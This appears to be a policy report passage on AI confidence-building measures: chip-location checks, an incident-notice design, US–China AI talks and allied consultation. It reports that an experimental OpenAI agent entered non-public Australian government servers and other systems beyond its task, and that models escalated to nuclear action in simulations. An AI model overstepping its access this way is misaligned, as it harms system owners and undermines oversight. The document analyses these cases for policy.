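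More specific disclosures would be more useful. For example, the Pentagon's 2022 plan for linking its forces uses AI to sort incoming information and includes nuclear command and control. A Russian or Chinese planner could reasonably wonder how close a language model gets to a launch decision. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations in which researchers gave five models the role of national leaders. All five escalated the conflict to some extent, and most chose violent or nuclear action in rare cases. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now old, but the planner would still have reason to wonder. Without revealing how the software works, Washington could publish which decisions it reserves for people and which official approves exceptions, as it already does in part for autonomous weapons.

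### Checking where chips are

Chips are easier to count than programs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor their use. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s or their equivalent (about $500,000 worth at 2025 prices) outside monitored sites. Those limits make the proposal arms control, but governments could borrow its methods for a much more modest confidence-building measure, such as telling each other where their largest data centres are and roughly how many chips each contains.

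Electricity use offers one check on how many chips a government declares. An H100 with its share of the servers and cooling uses about 1.4 kilowatts, so a site with 50,000 of them needs roughly 70 megawatts. If a government declared 10,000 chips at a site that drew 70 megawatts, other governments would have good reason to question the declaration. The check is only approximate because newer chips use more power each. It also can't show what the chips are used for, such as whether they run a model that designs weapons.

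A chip can also help to prove its own location. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and each one has to go there and back:

greatest possible distance = 100 kilometres × delay in milliseconds

If a chip in a Malaysian data centre responds to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 200 kilometres from the server. It cannot be in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a response from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can only slow the response down. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's cryptographic key and leaves it in Malaysia while the chip goes elsewhere, so the key has to be in tamper-resistant hardware.

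The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on controlled American chips sold abroad. Nvidia has developed optional software for this. Beijing is suspicious of such tracking, and in July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Allies could make a fair exchange in which Malaysia or Singapore accepts location checks and BIS makes licences easier to get. The checks would reassure Washington about smuggling, but not about Chinese companies that rent the chips remotely.

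### The Medicare breach

An accident in Australia in June 2026 shows what an incident notice between allies would need to contain. OpenAI was testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. The company asked the model to work as an agent and find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. According to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the agent had trouble finding the figures and got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system.

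The agent had run commands on the server through its public interface, without a password. It read program files, retrieved statistics and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no sign that it had accessed anyone's medical records, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later called the direct effects minor.

OpenAI's delay in reporting the Medicare breach caused more anger than the breach itself. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages. The breach happened early on 19 June, Australian time. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI models. OpenAI then searched billions of earlier runs, and only then found the Medicare breach. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company emailed a public address for reporting security flaws at 2:42 a.m.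 Canberra time on 10 September.

Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, opened the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived. By then, 92 days had passed since the breach. OpenAI was responsible for 83 of those days and the Australian government for nine.

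Albanese complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* also finds fault with Australia's procedures, which were designed for malicious hackers and did not fit an accident caused by an American company's software.

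### Designing an incident notice

The notice below is an illustrative design for frontier developers and allied governments.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Threshold | An AI agent enters or changes someone else's computer system without permission, or uses a key it was not given. Blocked attempts go into a monthly list |
| Deadline | 24 hours after the developer's staff have good reason to suspect an incident, even if they have not confirmed it |
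| Contents | The affected system, the time, what the agent did, whether it is still running, whether the flaw is still open, what remains unknown, and a contact who answers day and night |
| Recipient | A national cyber duty desk, by telephone and secure message. The desk must acknowledge receipt within four hours and alert the system's owner, the AI safety institute and the head of government's office |
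| Copy | The developer's home government |
| Follow-up | An update after three days, a technical report after 15, and a correction as soon as the developer finds a mistake |

OpenAI's agents affected four Australian bodies, and these cases are a good test of the threshold. The Medicare portal case clearly meets it, as does the case of a Victorian health agency's reporting system, where agents used an exposed access key. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents failed to get past the access controls and seem to have downloaded only public material, so that case would go into the monthly list instead.

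The fourth case is harder. A crime-statistics tool in New South Wales gives credentials to every visitor's browser, and an OpenAI model used the tool to obtain system settings and logs as well as public figures. OpenAI could not be certain whether the owner had meant to publish the settings and logs. In doubtful cases, the developer should send a notice and let the owner decide.

The next table assumes that OpenAI's 24 hours began on 12 August and that Services Australia would have worked as fast as it did in September.

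| Date in 2026 | What happened | With the notice |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent enters the Medicare portal | No change |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the breach | The 24 hours begin |
| 13 August | | The duty desk, the prime minister's office and Services Australia know |
| About 17 August | | Services Australia confirms the flaw |
| 10–11 September | OpenAI sends its email, and staff open it the next day | |
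| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw | |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of the breach | |

Services Australia would have confirmed the flaw about four weeks earlier, and criminals would have had less time to find it. Albanese's office would have known 37 days sooner. The follow-up rule might also have helped. OpenAI reported in its first email that it had no evidence the model had accessed credentials, but 18 days later it publicly listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. The two passages may refer to different things, but a technical report with a fixed date would have forced OpenAI to explain the difference.

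The notice would not have prevented the breach or shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded it. On 24 July, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), published a warning about the Hugging Face incident, apparently unaware that an OpenAI agent had been inside an Australian government server five weeks earlier. It would be useful to also require developers to search past runs within two weeks of any serious incident. Developers also need to monitor agents while the agents are working. People familiar with the investigation said OpenAI did not notice the Hugging Face intrusion until well after others had contained it, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

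A 24-hour deadline will produce false alarms, and duty officers who receive hundreds a week will start to ignore them. The design therefore keeps failed attempts out of the urgent channel. If there were still too many reports in the first months, governments could limit urgent notices to public agencies, hospitals, banks and utilities.

Australia's planned AI regulator would be able to penalise companies that do not notify the government quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. PM&C's review also recommends looking at ways to encourage reports of near misses, such as legal protection for those who disclose them. The review does not specify a deadline, so Australia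 could still choose one that matches South Korea's draft 24-hour rule.

### Objections to CBMs

Sceptics call CBMs cheap talk, because a government that plans to attack can send friendly messages too. But a message can be informative even if some senders lie. Suppose a government finds a foreign AI agent in its servers and thinks there is a 20% chance that a spy agency sent it. Suppose also that developers report 90% of genuine accidents within a day, and that spies send a false accident report in 30% of their operations. With these invented numbers, the chance of espionage is:

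after a report: (0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 8%

after silence: (0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 64%

A report reduces suspicion even though spies sometimes file false ones, and the absence of a report increases it. If spies filed false reports as often as honest developers filed true ones, suspicion would be 20% with or without a report, and reporting would not help the victim tell them apart. Lying therefore has to be risky, as it is when the victim can check a report against its own logs. The difference in suspicion could have mattered much more if OpenAI's agent had entered a Chinese health server than it did in Canberra.

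Another objection is that inspectors cannot examine software as they examine missiles. Fujimoto and Benz describe how, under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, experts used neutron measurements to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. They know of no comparable measurement that would reveal a model's harmful behaviour in advance, and methods for interpreting a model's internal workings are not yet good enough to convince all experts. This is a serious problem for any treaty that bans dangerous models, and for system cards on military ones. It matters less for incident notices, signed videos and chip locations, because checking logs, signatures and signal delays does not require examining the model itself.

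Companies hold most of the facts about advanced AI. In the Cold War, governments owned the missiles and the information about them, whereas Australia depended on OpenAI to learn that it had been breached. Voluntary sharing is unreliable when the facts are embarrassing. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI confirmed that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site only after Reuters reported it. Governments can make notices compulsory, as Australia intends to do.

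AI companies may not strongly oppose mandatory reporting. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that it was "better to inform, even with partial information" and that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting (Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Anthropic's head of safeguards said his company would have given notice within days. The developer's home government should also receive a copy of every notice, because OpenAI could tell a foreign government that a breach was an accident, but only the US government could assure it that no American agency had ordered the breach.

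## US–China talks on AI and the place of allies in them

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. It should give US officials a direct way to explain to Beijing what happened if an American AI agent enters a Chinese hospital's server, as an OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare portal. US allies take no part in the talks, although the results could affect their chip companies, power grids and armed forces.

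### From Geneva to Washington

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology, and the delegations issued no joint statement. They held no second round before Biden left office.

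In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in 2022, and American officials had been urging China to match it. The Lima statement includes no way to check compliance, and neither country probably planned to let a machine make that decision. But both governments published the commitment, so each can hold the other to it.

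Talks resumed when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful AI models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead in AI. A more positive assessment published by Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) credited the summit with helping to bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks.

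Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI again in New York on 20 September, the same day as their trade talks, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The subjects included sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats (Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*).

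Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI agreement seventh. The two countries agreed to hold an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

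The agreement followed a month of bitter argument about AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic set off calls for stricter regulation. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that such regulation would require cooperation with China. Trump called fears of human extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while the Chinese leadership and media accused Amodei of fearmongering to help the United States.

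The White House said that the US and China had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese text, however, calls it AI throughout.

### What Shenzhen produced

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how each side tests advanced models before release and how to keep human judgement in command (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders.

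The main result on AI is known only from the American side. The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement in two ways: people would take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and AI would not act alone in "major military actions". The second version is much narrower and would probably not cover a drone that picks and attacks a single truck.

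Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention such an agreement. It quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The American claim may still be accurate, since government summaries often omit things. But a Chinese officer who has only the published Chinese account has no new rule to follow. By 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

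| Meeting | Result on AI | Public confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Exchange of views | Both governments |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Both governments |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Plans for further talks and a protocol against misuse by non-state groups | Details of the protocol from Bessent |
| Washington, September 2026 | AI Dialogue and incident channel | Both governments |
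| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent only |

The incident channel was also still mostly a plan. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. It is unclear whether officials held the separate round of the AI Dialogue due in November. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

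### Which measures could come first

Misuse by non-state groups is probably the easiest subject for US–China talks. A terrorist who uses a model to design a pathogen threatens both countries, and neither government gains from such an attack. Bessent's May protocol was about such groups, and in September Xi proposed guarding together against "the misuse or malicious use of AI".

Unofficial meetings have done some of the preparation for official talks. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have brought together American and Chinese experts on AI and national security since 2019. In a separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, leading scientists including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao agreed in Beijing in March 2024 on several "red lines", under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction,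 or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. Scientists can discuss losing control of an AI system more openly than officials, who might have to admit that it had happened. But scientists cannot commit their governments, and some of the Chinese participants may have little influence on the officials who would run a hotline.

The next table suggests where each government could start.

| Danger | First step | American side | Chinese side | Main difficulty |
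|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into foreign computers | A warning with a contact who can answer questions | The cybersecurity agency CISA | The national computer emergency team, CNCERT | The two states also hack each other on purpose |
| A terrorist uses a model to make a biological weapon | Compare ways of testing safeguards | CAISI | Laboratories in the China AI Safety and Development Association | Good test questions are dangerous in themselves |
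| A developer loses control of a model | Agree on warning signs that developers must report | CAISI and the developers | The Cyberspace Administration and the developers | A report reveals what the model can do |

The Chinese association is a network of laboratories and universities set up in 2025 as a counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. It has experts but no power over companies. The Cyberspace Administration regulates public AI services, so it would probably have to order a Chinese company to report an accident. CAISI also looks for flaws in foreign models, so Chinese engineers may hesitate to show it weaknesses in their own. Military accidents would need a separate line of communication between the two countries' armed forces.

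Cyber incidents are the most urgent subject because AI agents have already broken into other organisations' systems. They also have the most discouraging history. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that their governments would not hack companies to steal trade secrets, and set up regular ministerial meetings and a hotline. Security companies saw less Chinese hacking of American businesses in the following year, though the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. An AI channel could fail in the same way if either side used it to pass off espionage as an accident. Bessent is already blaming "dangerous" Chinese models for cyberattacks.

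### The case against AI arms control

Opponents of AI arms control think the United States would keep an agreement that China could secretly break. An American company that exceeded a limit on training would risk exposure by employees, journalists and courts. Chinese whistle-blowers have much less protection, and foreign inspectors would struggle to tell what a Chinese data centre was training.

The 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, is a bad precedent. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons, but the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people.

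The size of the American lead makes cheating more dangerous. Ferren's estimate, made after the June order on Anthropic's models, put leading Chinese models three to eight months behind. If both countries promised to pause for a year and only the United States did so, China could finish four to nine months ahead:

12 − 8 = 4 months, and 12 − 3 = 9 months

This calculation assumes that Chinese developers would progress as quickly without new American models to learn from, which is doubtful. Even so, a president would be reckless to accept such a pause without a reliable way to check on China. Bessent considers the American lead the best defence against Chinese models, and Trump told the Shenzhen meeting that he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

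People who favour narrow measures can accept most of this. A warning about a runaway agent does not limit how large a model either country trains, and if China never sends one, the United States is no worse off than before the channel existed. Bessent said that human involvement in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". The argument works well for warnings and general testing methods, but not for limits on computing power, such as those in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, because one side's cheating would directly harm the other.

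Opponents also worry that once a president has presented talks as an achievement, even talks about a hotline, officials may hold back new export controls to keep the talks going. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Washington eased some chip controls around the Beijing summit, but three days before the Shenzhen meeting it announced new limits on Chinese companies' remote use of chips, and Xi still met Trump. China may try harder to link the talks to export controls if Washington comes to value the talks more.

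US and Chinese leaders have each accused supporters of limits on AI of helping the other country. This makes a treaty limiting the size of models very unlikely for now, whatever its merits, so only narrower measures are realistic.

### What allies stand to lose

There is little public evidence of what the Japanese, South Korean, Taiwanese or European governments heard before or after the 2026 summits. The published terms of the September agreement do not mention allies, and there is no sign that any of them had a chance to comment on a draft.

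The allies' most concrete worry is that Washington could trade away chip controls. Around the time of the Beijing summit, the Commerce Department cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. China was also seeking a wider rollback of export controls and an end to American arms sales to Taiwan, according to Asia Times. The Stanford DigiChina forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* notes that the United States also loosened trade in mid-range chips and equipment while keeping strict control over advanced lithography. This loosening gives the Dutch another reason to resist tighter limits on ASML's older machines.

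None of this proves that the administration exchanged controls for an AI agreement. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, and Chinese companies have ordered few of them. But he handles tariffs, chips and AI with the same Chinese counterparts. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule, which determines whether Nexperia can buy American goods freely, ends on the same day. Washington and Beijing settled that rule without the Dutch in 2025 and could do so again.

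Taiwan has more at stake in the talks than chip sales. The White House did not mention Taiwan in its summary of the May summit (The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump’s China visit highlights trade deals*). In November, Xinhua quoted Trump as saying that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. American presidents have often said this, so it is not necessarily a concession, but officials in Taipei would want Washington to tell them whether it was discussed in connection with any other issue.

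A military agreement would affect allies too. American forces in Japan and South Korea train and plan with their hosts, who would need to know which weapons require a human decision. Taiwan's defenders might depend on drones that can keep operating when China jams their radio links. A promise to keep humans in control of "major military actions" would probably allow such drones, but one covering "any military decisions" might not.

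Allies also risk missing warnings that Beijing gives Washington. Governments often share sensitive information on condition that the recipient does not pass it on. If Beijing told Washington that a Chinese AI agent was spreading through industrial software, such a condition could keep Washington from alerting Japan, even if the same software controlled pumps in Osaka. American negotiators should therefore get permission in advance to relay urgent warnings to countries in danger. China could reasonably ask for the same right to warn its own partners.

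Problems over testing would develop more slowly. If CAISI and Chinese laboratories agreed on common methods, the two largest AI powers could bypass the guidance that Britain, Japan and Singapore had just written through their own network. The three countries could avoid this by offering that guidance as a starting point, which would also save the negotiators some work.

Allies would still gain from a working US–China channel. A war that began with a misread AI accident would endanger Japan, South Korea and Taiwan before it endangered the US mainland. Allies have no reason to want the talks to fail, but it is in their interest to hear about them early enough to influence them.

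### NATO and the missile talks, 1979–1987

The United States has negotiated with a rival over the security of US allies before. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile nuclear missile that could reach all of Western Europe but not the United States. On 12 December 1979, NATO ministers decided that the United States would put 572 new missiles in five European countries from 1983 and would meanwhile offer the Soviet Union talks to limit such weapons on both sides.

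NATO used two committees. A High Level Group of defence officials worked on the number and type of missiles. A Special Consultative Group of senior foreign ministry officials, chaired by an American, followed the arms talks. At its regular meetings during the Geneva negotiations, American officials explained what they planned to propose and what the Soviets had said, and allied officials could object before Washington fixed its next position. The chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, also briefed allied ambassadors in Brussels.

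The United States still negotiated alone, but European governments influenced its position. West German politicians had promoted eliminating intermediate-range missiles on both sides, and Reagan proposed this in November 1981. Some Pentagon officials liked the proposal because they expected Moscow to refuse. When the talks stalled, European leaders pressed for a more flexible offer, and in March 1983 Reagan proposed equal limits above zero as an interim step.

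Japan was outside NATO but within range of Soviet SS-20 missiles. A deal covering only Europe would have let the Soviets keep those missiles or move more of them to Asia, so Japan pressed the United States directly for a worldwide limit. At one stage the two superpowers were ready to leave 100 warheads in Soviet Asia. The treaty they signed in December 1987 banned the missiles everywhere, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. Gorbachev had his own reasons for accepting this, so the outcome was not due to Japan's lobbying alone.

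Consultation also failed at important moments. In July 1982, Nitze and his Soviet counterpart worked out a private compromise on a walk in the Jura mountains. Washington rejected it without consulting the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, who later said he would have supported it. In Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish all ballistic missiles. Britain's and France's nuclear forces largely depended on such missiles, but neither ally had any warning. Margaret Thatcher flew to Camp David the next month and persuaded Reagan to reaffirm nuclear deterrence in a joint statement.

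### A similar group for AI

An AI version could start with Britain, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and the European Commission. American negotiators would describe their plans to the group before each round and report back within a few days. A second group of technical officials could compare incident definitions and testing methods. Taiwan would probably need separate briefings for diplomatic reasons. Bessent's staff would have to attend because they are running the talks, and other diplomats could give only second-hand answers.

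The group would need a short list of subjects that Washington promises not to settle with Beijing before allies have commented. Controls on chipmaking tools, military commitments that bind joint forces, and the relaying of warnings would be sensible choices. Routine exchanges about testing could go ahead without consulting allies first.

European governments in the 1980s had leverage that most allies lack now, because the American missiles had to be based on their territory and each parliament could refuse them. The Netherlands delayed its decision until 1985 and never received any. The INF Treaty also required the five countries chosen to host the missiles to admit Soviet inspectors, so the United States signed a separate agreement with those countries. The Dutch and Japanese governments have comparable power over chip-making tools. Although Trump can approve the sale of an Nvidia chip without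 allied consent, he cannot promise China an ASML machine unless the Dutch government allows its export.

Secrecy would be a problem, as it was for NATO. A member might leak an American position to protect its own exporters, though keeping the group small would help. Preventing another Reykjavik would be harder, because NATO's committees worked best when negotiators moved slowly from one prepared position to the next, whereas the main AI agreements of 2026 have come out of presidential summits. It would help if American officials at least told allies before Miami which chip controls, if any, Trump is prepared to discuss.
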